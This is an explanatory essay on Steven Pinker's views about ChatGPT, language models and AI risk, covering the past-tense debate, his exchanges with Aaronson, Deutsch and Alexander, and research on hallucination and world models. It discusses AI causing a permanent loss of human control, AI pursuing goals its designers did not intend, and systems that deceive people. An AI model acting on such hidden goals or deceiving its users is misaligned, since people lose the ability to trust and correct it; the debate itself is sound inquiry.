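# Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and large language models since 2022

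## Pinker's position before ChatGPT

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University who studies language and the mind and writes about both for general readers. He is among the best-known academic critics of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) may wipe out humanity. He had published most of that criticism by 2018, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It draws on a theory of what thinking is that he has defended since at least the 1990s, and on a long dispute among psychologists about how people form the past tense of English verbs.

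### Thinking as information processing

Pinker holds the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is information processing. He wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that the mind is what the brain does, not the brain itself, and that information does not depend on the material that carries it. His 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* explains knowledge, reasoning and purpose in these terms. Knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that correspond to states of the world. Reasoning is the physical transformation of those patterns in ways that preserve the correspondence, so that true beliefs lead to more true beliefs. A purpose is a goal state, and the system acts to reduce the difference between that state and its present one, much as a thermostat does.

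This belief implies that machines could think in principle, and Pinker does not deny it. In the same essay he called AI an "existence proof" of the theory. His doubts are about which computations a particular machine performs, and whether they resemble the ones that make people intelligent.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Given "Yesterday the bell", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "rang" and a very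 low one to "ringed". After this training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. To generate text, a program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Nobody types rules of grammar or facts about bells into the network, so any it has are in the weights. As a result, a model can hallucinate, which means it produces a false statement fluently and with apparent confidence (Pinker also calls this "confabulation"). This has also led to a continuing argument over whether the weights contain a world model, an internal representation of people, objects, events and causes that a system can reason with, or only patterns among words.

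### The past-tense dispute

Psychologists were arguing about networks without rules long before anyone built a language model. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a small network that turned verb stems into past tenses. One layer of units stood for short sequences of sounds in the stem, another stood for sequences in the past form, and every unit in the first layer was connected to every unit in the second. Training strengthened or weakened the connections whenever the output was wrong. The network learned to handle many regular and irregular verbs, and while learning it made some of the mistakes that children make, such as "bringed". No unit corresponded to a word or a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a "rule" of grammar might be just a convenient description of what the connections do.

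Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied at great length in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They argued that a speaker who says *walked* applies a rule: take the stem, add *-d*, and let the ordinary sound pattern of English turn the *d* into a *t* after a *k*. The rule works even for a verb the speaker has never heard before, because it refers only to "stem", a blank that any verb can fill. Irregular forms such as *rang* have to be memorised. They fall into families (*ring/rang*, *sing/sang*, *spring/sprang*) because families are easier to remember, but a similar verb may not belong. The past tense of *bring* is *brought*, and the past tense of *wring*, which sounds exactly like *ring*, is *wrung*. A network that receives only sounds must treat *ring* and *wring* alike. It also cannot account for why a general "ringed the city with artillery". Speakers use the regular form here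 because they sense that the verb comes from the noun *ring*, and nouns have no irregular past tense.

Rumelhart and McClelland held that a single mechanism produced both *walked* and *rang*, by associating the sounds of stems with the sounds of past tenses. When they tested the trained network on 72 regular verbs it had not met before, it failed on 24 by Pinker and Prince's count. For six of these, including *jump* and *soak*, no answer reached the threshold. *Squat* came out as "squakt" and *mail* as "membled". Pinker and Prince attributed the failures to the lack of a rule with a blank that any stem could fill. They argued that the network had learned responses to particular sounds, so an unfamiliar combination could leave it with no usable response.

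In *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (1993), Prasada and Pinker found that people accepted "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb *spling*, but not "nust" for *nist*, as one would expect if irregular forms spread by resemblance to existing verbs. But people added the regular ending to the odd-sounding *ploamph* as readily as to *plip*, whereas the 1986 network did worse the less a new verb resembled those it was trained on.

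The paper proved less about networks in general than many readers supposed. In September 1988 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad challenged it in an email newsletter. In their reply, which survives in AIList Digest's *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that networks could not learn the past tense. "There may be some nets that can learn it," they wrote, but their question was how children learn it. Harnad found the paper ambiguous on this point, and thought a default ending was the sort of regularity that a better statistical learner would pick up.

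Harnad was right about that. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained a newer kind of network on 4,039 English verbs, keeping some back for testing. It got about 99% of the unseen regular verbs right, with no knowledge of phonology built in. It produced no blends such as "ated", and its errors on unseen irregular verbs were forms like "throwed", which a person who had never heard *threw* might say. Its results for invented verbs correlated only moderately with people's (0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones), though better than those of a rule-based program (0.35 and 0.36). Kirov and Cotterell deliberately left open whether the network had in effect acquired a rule. Their result refutes the belief, which they found still common among linguists, that neural networks are no use for language. It is much weaker evidence against the claim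 about children, since a network can reach the right answer in a different way.

Pinker has said that he spent years on irregular verbs because they bear on larger questions. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Language, Reason, and the Future of Violence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that verbs tap "two of the mechanisms that make intelligence possible", memory and rules. A researcher who sees two mechanisms at work in *walked* and *rang* is unlikely to think of intelligence as a single substance, and Pinker's case against AI catastrophe starts from the view that it is not one.

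### The argument in *Enlightenment Now*

Pinker argued against fears of existential risk from AI in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book which argues that human life has been getting better. He adapted the argument for Popular Science in *We’re told to fear robots*. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Those who worry about it usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They often expect superintelligence to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that humans can.

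Pinker thinks this worry treats intelligence as a power that animals have a little of, people have more of, and some future machine will have without limit. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each containing knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. On this view, a program that recognises faces or simulates the climate is not a step towards one that does everything. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", and he calls AGI a "barely coherent" notion.

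Pinker also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, humans have both the ability to reason and the desire to beat rivals because both came from natural selection, which is a competition. Engineers who design an intelligent system don't need to give it that desire.

Pinker argues that even a very intelligent machine would have to acquire knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against the world, one domain at a time. He contrasts it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can calculate the future because it knows the position and momentum of every particle. Faster chips would not speed up those real-world tests, and the internet could not replace them because it holds a finite amount of information. A machine trying to improve itself would also need chip factories, energy and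 raw materials, and without people to supply them it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

The remaining premise is that engineers test and correct what they build. Pinker applies it to alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In one standard story, people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but cannot work out what a sentence means. In his view, interpreting what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence itself. In the 2019 essay, he supported the point about testing by noting that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen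 by more than 95% from their peaks, as governments and engineers learned from the statistics. The decline is impressive, but it involved accidents that society survived and could study.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, admired the book but was not persuaded by this part of it. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he considered other dangers more urgent than AI but answered Pinker's premises nearly one by one. He wrote that general problem-solving ability seems real, since Newton had more of it than most people, and that nothing suggests a brain small enough to pass through the birth canal has reached the limit set by physics. A mammoth might have dismissed early humans as clever but weak, he argued, and would have been proved wrong over a few thousand generations. He also doubted that people could be trusted not to build a destructive machine, since they had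 built nuclear weapons.

Aaronson's sharpest objection is that Pinker's argument is in tension with itself. If goals are separate from intelligence, a very intelligent system can pursue a goal that looks insane to everyone else. Pinker answers the dam story by saying that an intelligent system would understand what people meant. It might well understand and still pursue something different, because it need not share their wishes. The dam story does fail as an example of misunderstanding. But Pinker uses the separation of intelligence from goals to show that AI need not be hostile, and the same separation shows that it need not be friendly. The reassurance therefore has to come from the testing.

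### The 2022 exchange with Scott Aaronson

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote fluent prose but also made absurd mistakes. By 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander were debating whether larger versions would stop making them. Pinker wrote an essay on the question. Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, published it with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

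Pinker separated the question of whether the human mind works like GPT-3 from the question of what such a network can do, much as he and Prince had done in 1988. He thought the mind works differently. The model needed half a trillion words of training, which he estimated at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children manage well after three years. He described it as a "text extrapolator" without a world model, whereas people use language to express and grasp intentions. On the second question, he admitted that the model's abilities had refuted his intuitions.

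The other question was whether enlarging such models would lead to AGI. Pinker made some predictions about this, but he also rejected the terms of the question. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and argued that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules can be stupid under college rules.

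Aaronson said he had no definition of superintelligence and gave an example instead. A computer that simulated Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, at a thousand times the speed would find special relativity within hours if it were given the physics of 1904. If thousands of equally fast simulations of von Neumann and Jane Austen were added, these machines would soon be the main intellectual force on earth. Pinker accepts the computational theory of mind, and anyone who accepts that theory has to allow that this is possible in principle. Whether people can build a superintelligence then becomes an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

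Pinker replied that nobody was building AI by copying brains, and that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, citing his 1950s proposal to solve the world's troubles with a world government. He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster achieves next to nothing, and that faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. Aaronson answered in the comments that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's gift for finding short cuts through the possible theories, as well as the extra speed. This refutes Pinker's point about search. His point about experiments holds up better, and Aaronson had already conceded it in his first reply, where the simulated Einstein has to wait for human physicists to report their results.

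A second round followed in July, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker defends *g*, the general statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. This raised the question of why, if people can have more or less of some general ability, a machine could not have more than any person. Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people but does not explain how any of them thinks, just as a magazine's overall score for a car does not explain how its engine works. He added that computers had beaten everyone at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s, and that this had not helped them to cure cancer. He then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognise on sight, though no one will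 ever encounter them. By "incoherent" he meant that something is not "physically realizable".

Aaronson called this a big departure from what he had taken Pinker to be saying. Aaronson considers an idea coherent if people would recognise the thing on seeing it, and Pinker now seemed to grant that they would. They still disagreed about what physics permits. Aaronson again cited the birth canal and the brain's limited energy supply as reasons to doubt that evolution had come near the physical limit. Aaronson had the stronger argument in this exchange. Analysing a meaningful word cannot show that the thing it describes will never exist, so Pinker would need evidence about machines. Superman is a weak substitute because Einstein's brain did exist, whereas nobody knows of any mechanism for X-ray vision.

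In his June reply to Aaronson, Pinker listed mass unemployment, systems that sort people unfairly and systems that deceive them as hazards of AI. He expected each to need its own mix of policies and fixes, as falls, fires and drownings do.

### Main statements since November 2022

Pinker has discussed AI in a public dialogue with the physicist David Deutsch, and on these occasions:

- **February 2023:** an interview about ChatGPT with the *Harvard Gazette*, the university's news publication.
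- **2023:** an email discussion with the commentator Richard Hanania, which Hanania published as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*.
- **September to November 2026:** a public dispute with Scott Alexander over the danger from AI.

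## What language models understand, and how they differ from human minds

People who say that a language model understands something may mean that it writes fluent prose that fits the request, or that it answers common-sense questions correctly, including ones so obvious that hardly anyone writes the answers down. They may instead mean that it has a world model and works out its answers from that. A system could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Pinker has granted since 2023 that ChatGPT writes fluent prose that fits the request. He took its failures of common sense as evidence that it had no world model, and most of the later research bears on that inference.

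### Mabel at noon

In a February 2023 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, Pinker said that ChatGPT can write plausible, relevant and well-structured prose "without any understanding of the world", by which he meant that it has no overt goals and no explicitly represented facts. Its ability surprised him, as GPT-3's had. He would not have guessed that a system working from statistical patterns in half a trillion words could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump, because, he said, people cannot intuitively picture the patterns in so much text. If he was right, good prose was no longer evidence of understanding, and the remaining test was common sense.

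For 25 years Pinker had begun his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI still lacked common sense, and he feared that ChatGPT would make the demonstration obsolete. He asked it whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. ChatGPT replied that this was not specified. Pinker concluded that it did not grasp that people live continuously and stay dead once they die, and he attributed this to its never having come across a text that made these facts explicit.

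ChatGPT's answer was plainly wrong, but Pinker's explanation of it is doubtful. He mentioned that ChatGPT correctly denied that goldfish wear underpants, and few texts make that explicit either. So the model could infer at least some facts that its training text never states. The reply about Mabel also resembles a careful answer to a logic puzzle, where a solver should assume nothing beyond the premises. One such answer cannot show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it.

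Current models answer the Mabel question correctly. Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, listed it among several limits that AI soon passed, along with an older problem about adding one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could solve. But repeating Pinker's exact words to a new model proves little, because the interview is on the web and may be in the model's training text, so variants make a better test. *GPT-4 Can’t Reason* (2023) supplied one in which Mable has a heart rate at 9 a.m. and a blood pressure at 7 p.m., and dies at 11 p.m. GPT-4 did not give a plain yes when asked whether she was alive at noon.

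In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues extended this idea by having a program generate short stories that test physical and social common sense. The 147 people tested generally did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the result is weak evidence about the newest ones. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that current models often appear to understand language and the physical and social worlds in a deep, humanlike way.

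ChatGPT has made other odd mistakes about time besides the one about Mabel. *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive in December?* reports that ChatGPT, when asked in casual language whether mammoths were alive in December, answered "surprisingly, yes, in a way!" It had taken "December" to mean any December in the last few thousand years. The post suggests that the model tends to give answers that justify the user's question. That seems more likely than ignorance, since any large collection of text mentions many times that mammoths are extinct.

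### Why models invent facts

ChatGPT had also produced the claim that four women had been president of the United States, among them Luci Baines Johnson from 1973 to 1977. She is a daughter of President Lyndon Johnson, and Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford were president in those years. In December 2023, in Quillette's *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, Pinker said that human feedback had since removed a similar error, in which Hillary Clinton had been president. But when he asked ChatGPT for his own biography, about a quarter of the statements were wrong. The biography listed his doctoral supervisor as "the psychologist Stephen Jay Gould". His supervisor was the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, while Gould was a palaeontologist and an intellectual adversary of Pinker's.

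In October 2025 Pinker told James Marriott, in *The Last Enlightenment Man*, that the tendency to hallucinate is "built into the architecture" of language models, and that this is why he doesn't use AI much.

A month earlier, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, had published a mathematical account that supports only part of this. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, began with a simpler task than writing. Suppose that a judge sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and has to say which are which. Any language model can serve as the judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which does badly at judging must also do badly at writing:

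error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero. So when a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, good pretraining guarantees that it will produce false ones.

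Birthdays are a clear case because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

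A person who doesn't know an answer can say "I don't know", and so could a model. Kalai and colleagues say models guess instead because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

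The account applies to any system trained to match the distribution of a body of text, whatever its architecture and whether or not it predicts one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues also deny that hallucination is inevitable after further training. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. That example is rather weak, because such a program is very unlike ChatGPT. They also cite other theoretical work in which models that generalise beyond their training text must either produce some invalid statements or lose much of their variety. Pinker was therefore wrong to blame the architecture, but he was right to expect the problem to last. Highfield (2026), writing in *How Science Works* in October, still described confident nonsense as normal for AI. He reported a new method for estimating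 how uncertain a network's predictions are, though nobody has yet shown that it detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

The theory also weakens hallucination as evidence about understanding. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the earlier version, which Kalai developed with Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Because the mathematics has no other notion of truth, it cannot show whether a model represents the world. Even a system with an excellent world model would have no way to infer a birthday. The error about Luci Baines Johnson and female presidents is better evidence for Pinker's view of early ChatGPT than a wrong birthday would be, because lists of presidents are everywhere in the training text, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often. But later models have largely stopped making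 errors of this sort.

Some other blunders came from weaknesses of particular models. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

### Facts in the weights

Pinker told Quillette that a language model does not represent facts about the world and holds "only a statistical composite of words" that often appear near one another. In the earlier Gazette interview, he said that a fact in such a system is "smeared across billions of tiny adjustments", so no one can trace it to a source the way one could by asking a human writer.

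These are separate claims, and the one about sources has held up better. Usually, no one can tell from a model's weights which document a particular fact came from. Developers have worked around this by connecting chatbots to search engines, so the chatbots can link to the pages they used. Readers can check those pages, but anything the model adds from its weights still comes without a source.

Research has given less support to the claim that models represent only words. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it processes text, contain information about whether its answer is likely to be true. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was weaker after the later training that made it a better assistant, so that training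 caused part of GPT-4's apparent failure to recognize what it doesn't know.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model produced "Austin", they found activity corresponding to Texas, a word the sentence did not contain. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model produced "Sacramento". The model was therefore using a stored relation between states and capitals, not just an association between "Dallas" and "Austin". They also found activity that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones and suppresses the model's default refusal to answer. Some hallucinations seemed to occur when the model recognized a name but had little information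 about the person. Their methods gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Good evidence also supports Pinker's side. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same general kind on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb for extending orbits.

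These experiments suggest that "without any understanding of the world" was too strong, at least for models after 2023. Language models contain some representations that work as facts about cities and states, and use them in reasoning. But correct predictions do not prove that a model has the right theory of what it predicts. Pinker could still insist that a real world model needs explicit symbols for people, objects and causes, so a collection of partial models spread across the weights would not count, however well it worked. He would then need a reason to think that people have something better. So far he has offered only hallucination, as a hint that models use a different method from people.

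### How children learn

Pinker's argument about learning is stronger. He told the Gazette that hearing half a trillion words, at three words a second for eight hours a day, would take 15,000 years. That rate comes to about 31.5 million words a year, so it would actually take about 15,900 years. He has since used a figure of 30,000 years, which at the same rate means almost a trillion words. A child listening at that rate for three years hears about 95 million words, less than one five-thousandth of the half trillion.

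This shows that children and language models learn differently. Children either begin with some innate guidance, as Pinker believes, or get information that is not in the words, or both. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model's half trillion words also teach it law, chemistry and the style of Donald Trump, which no three-year-old knows. It also leaves open whether the model ends up understanding anything, since a system can learn an ability very inefficiently and still have it.

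In a conversation with Pinker on Nonzero, the writer Robert Wright compared pretraining with the evolution of the human brain. On that view, the fair comparison is between a model's training and everything that prepared a child to learn. This is a reasonable objection to the arithmetic, but it depends on Pinker's main point, that the child does not start from nothing.

Pinker gave Quillette other reasons for thinking that children learn language differently from models. Children hear people talk about toys, pets and bedtime, and use the situation to guess what the speaker means. Hearing children of deaf parents do not learn a language from radio or television alone. Toddlers say things like "Allgone sticky", whereas a half-trained language model produces incoherent strings of phrases. He allowed that a model might learn more like a child if its developers gave it sound and video, and the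 goal of dealing with people. Developers have since trained models on images, sound and video, so models no longer necessarily learn from text alone. Very few, though, learn mainly by talking with people about things in front of them both.

In the same interview, Pinker criticised the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had argued that nobody can acquire a grammar from examples without innate constraints on its form. ChatGPT seems to have acquired one without such constraints. It can tell that "Who do you believe the claim that John saw?" is ungrammatical, and that Tex does the pleasing in "Tex is eager to please" but not in "Tex is easy to please". Pinker admitted that he too would have thought this unlikely. He believes Chomsky should have argued that children learn differently from the models, as Pinker and Prince did about the past tense, rather than that the models lack competence.

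Tyler Cowen asked him in September 2025 whether it discouraged him that linguistics had had so little impact on language models. Pinker said that it did. But he argued, in Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), that the models contain some of its insights implicitly:

- Their many layers allow for patterns more abstract than individual words.
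- Their "attention heads" look for regularities between words that are far apart.
- They represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs, which is an indirect way of representing its meaning.
- They work on tokens, pieces of text that he said correspond more or less to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

The point about tokens is wrong in many cases. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K, while a linguist would divide it into "deep" and "seek". Layers and attention heads do help a network find the structure of sentences, but engineers use the same design for images and proteins, so it is weak evidence that a learner needs built-in knowledge of grammar in particular. Pinker also suspected that building in more linguistics would save computing power, though he said the models were too complex for him to be sure.

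When Cowen asked which way the models had pushed his intuitions, Pinker replied that they could do more than he would have guessed, and that his intuitions might be useless at such scales. He considered whether linguists and psychologists had been wrong to think that the mind needs rules and mental models, and whether it instead works entirely by statistical patterns. He still leaned towards thinking that the models do something humanlike by a very different method. He went a little further in *Steven Pinker*, a How I Write interview about writing, saying that if he were writing his earlier books now, he would have to give more weight to the power of extracting patterns from massive amounts of input.

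### AI prose and its uses

In that interview Pinker, who has written books on style, praised AI prose for its plain, sound sentences, its lack of academic jargon and its sensible ordering of ideas. He thought it better in these respects than the writing of most academics, lawyers and bureaucrats, but also generic and banal. He suggested that human feedback may have made it clear, or that averaging prose might remove convoluted constructions, much as merging the faces in a school yearbook produces a face more attractive than most of the originals. He called the averaging idea completely speculative. He also wondered whether asking for freshness in the prompt would make the prose less generic.

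Cowen asked when AI would write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda. Pinker answered that knowing who wrote a poem is part of how people judge it. He had told the Gazette that a collector might pay $100,000 for John F. Kennedy's golf clubs, though they are no different from other clubs of the time. When Cowen specified a blind test, Pinker said he didn't know, but that the models were already remarkably good at limericks and other strict forms. Pinker's point about authorship may well explain why readers will keep wanting human writers, but it doesn't show that the machine's poem is worse.

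Pinker expects AI to be useful where originality matters little. In 2023 he suggested that a language model could save people a lawyer's hourly fees by drafting wills and divorce agreements. By 2025 he was less hopeful about office work in general. He told Marriott that people have to discard or perfect the models' "third rate, barely passable" output.

He also hoped for search by meaning, which would help people who have an idea in mind but don't know the words a document uses for it. He told the Gazette that a real search engine of this kind would have a conceptual model of the world, with symbols for people, places, events and causes. Developers have since built search by meaning without those symbols. They train a neural network to turn texts into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search engine then returns the documents whose lists are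 closest to the query's.

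## Whether general intelligence is a coherent idea

OpenAI has said that its goal is AGI. When the Harvard Gazette asked Pinker in 2023 whether that goal was advisable or even possible, he called it "incoherent", in the way that a "general machine" is incoherent. He has changed the argument little since. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, wrote that people who predict catastrophe treat intelligence as a quantity of power, rising from animals through dull and clever people to AI and ending in omniscience. His case against this rests on three premises:

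1. Intelligence consists of mechanisms that solve particular kinds of problems in particular kinds of worlds.
2. IQ measures differences among people, and nobody can extend it upward into a scale for all possible minds.
3. Knowledge of the world comes from observation and experiment, which take time however fast a machine thinks.

Pinker concludes from these premises that AGI and superintelligence are confused notions, but the conclusion could be about any of three machines. An omniscient machine, which he calls an "everything-deducer", would work out everything by thinking. A do-everything machine would hold conversations, drive cars and perform surgery. A third machine might be ignorant of a great deal and unable to perform surgery, but still do most intellectual work better than people. The premises rule out the omniscient machine, which hardly anyone expects. Alexander and others who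 fear AI mostly have the third machine in mind, and the premises much less clearly rule that one out.

### Universal computers and specialised tools

In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Pinker to explain what was incoherent about AGI. Pinker replied that intelligence is a gadget, an algorithm that can solve certain problems in certain environments. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, objected to the word "algorithm". He said that in mathematics an algorithm must finish the calculation it was designed for, but somebody working on a problem in physics may come back a year later with a solution, an argument that there isn't one, or something else. Pinker accepted this and said he had meant a mechanism or a computer program, which might even be one for "executing human thought the way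 human thought happens to run". A mechanism that runs human thought isn't confined to one kind of problem, so Pinker's premise that intelligence is a gadget does not by itself exclude a general intelligence.

Deutsch's own argument starts from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop closely approximates one. Deutsch had proved that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, and a Turing machine can compute the same functions, though it may take far longer. A brain is a physical object, so some program must exist that would make a computer do what a brain does.

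Pinker agreed that such a program exists in theory, and that it could converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. He doubted that any company would build it by starting from universal computing, since the theory allows unlimited time and computing power. Deutsch agreed, and said that the universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, which somebody has to create.

So AGI is not a contradiction in terms like a square circle, as Pinker had more or less conceded to Aaronson in 2022. Deutsch also argued that no machine can be more than an AGI, because no computer can compute more than a universal one. But this limits only what a machine can compute at all, not its speed or memory. A machine that did ten years of a laboratory's thinking in an afternoon would be a superintelligence by most people's standards.

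Pinker's argument from engineering was stronger. He asked why anyone would want one machine that could both fly passengers across the Atlantic and do brain surgery. He argued that specialisation is everywhere in the human body and in technology because it is efficient, and that hoping ChatGPT will eventually drive is "just the wrong approach". Deutsch replied that fifty years ago the electronics in his washing machine could only have run a washing machine, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers now program one of those instead. Pinker said that nobody should try to play video games on that chip, and that a modern game needs a graphics processor. Deutsch conceded that the hardware for input and output would stay specialised.

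The graphics processor is an awkward example for Pinker, because developers now train most large neural networks on chips originally made for games. Language models have mostly supported Deutsch's view. Training one is very expensive, so a developer trains a single large model and sells it for translation, programming, legal drafting and many other uses. Pinker's remark about driving has held up better, as companies still build separate systems for cars.

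Deutsch also expected general machines because nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. In 1900, no one asked to plan the electricity supply of 2000 would have suggested studying uranium. A machine built that year to consider only the subjects that seemed relevant would never have invented nuclear power. Winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and people who were good at crosswords. Pinker said he could see why a machine that solves such problems would need "no constraints on knowledge", and questioned only whether it needed freedom in its goals. If he accepts that, he accepts most of what generality means for intellectual work. A system that can draw on any subject to solve a problem is general enough to worry Alexander, even if it can't do physical tasks such as changing a baby.

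### A scale for all minds

Pinker is right about IQ. Psychologists set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score shows where a person ranks among other people. If scores followed the bell curve all the way up, only about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and a score of 1,000 would be meaningless. In his emails with Pinker in 2023, Hanania suggested that arguments over *g*, the general factor behind IQ, had primed people to imagine that every species and machine can be ranked on a single scale. That may explain why the idea comes easily, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

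Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues more broadly that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test", and some 70 definitions collected by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, no two of which quite agree.

Legg and Hutter did find a common core in their collection, however: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That is close to the definition Pinker gave Aaronson. They turned it into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

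intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment with a goal in it, and V is the system's expected score in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Pinker says there are as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds, and the formula is consistent with this because it sums over every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Different weights would also rank some systems differently. A single scale for all minds is therefore coherent, but anyone who builds one has to decide which problems matter most.

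Alexander's argument doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. In his October 2026 reply to Pinker's letter, he wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the words, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. The comparison is sound, because a system that does better than another at nearly everything is smarter, even without a numerical score for either.

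Alexander then argued that intelligence does behave rather like a single thing. Psychologists have found something like *g* in rats. Reader, Hager and Laland found it in primates, MacLean and colleagues extended a similar finding to birds, and comparisons across species confirm the common-sense view that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. He argued that the same is true of AI, since the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

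The evidence from animals is weaker than this suggests. MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species two tasks that measure self-control, which is only a small part of intelligence. A factor found among species also provides little evidence about machines, which did not evolve and do not have biological neurons.

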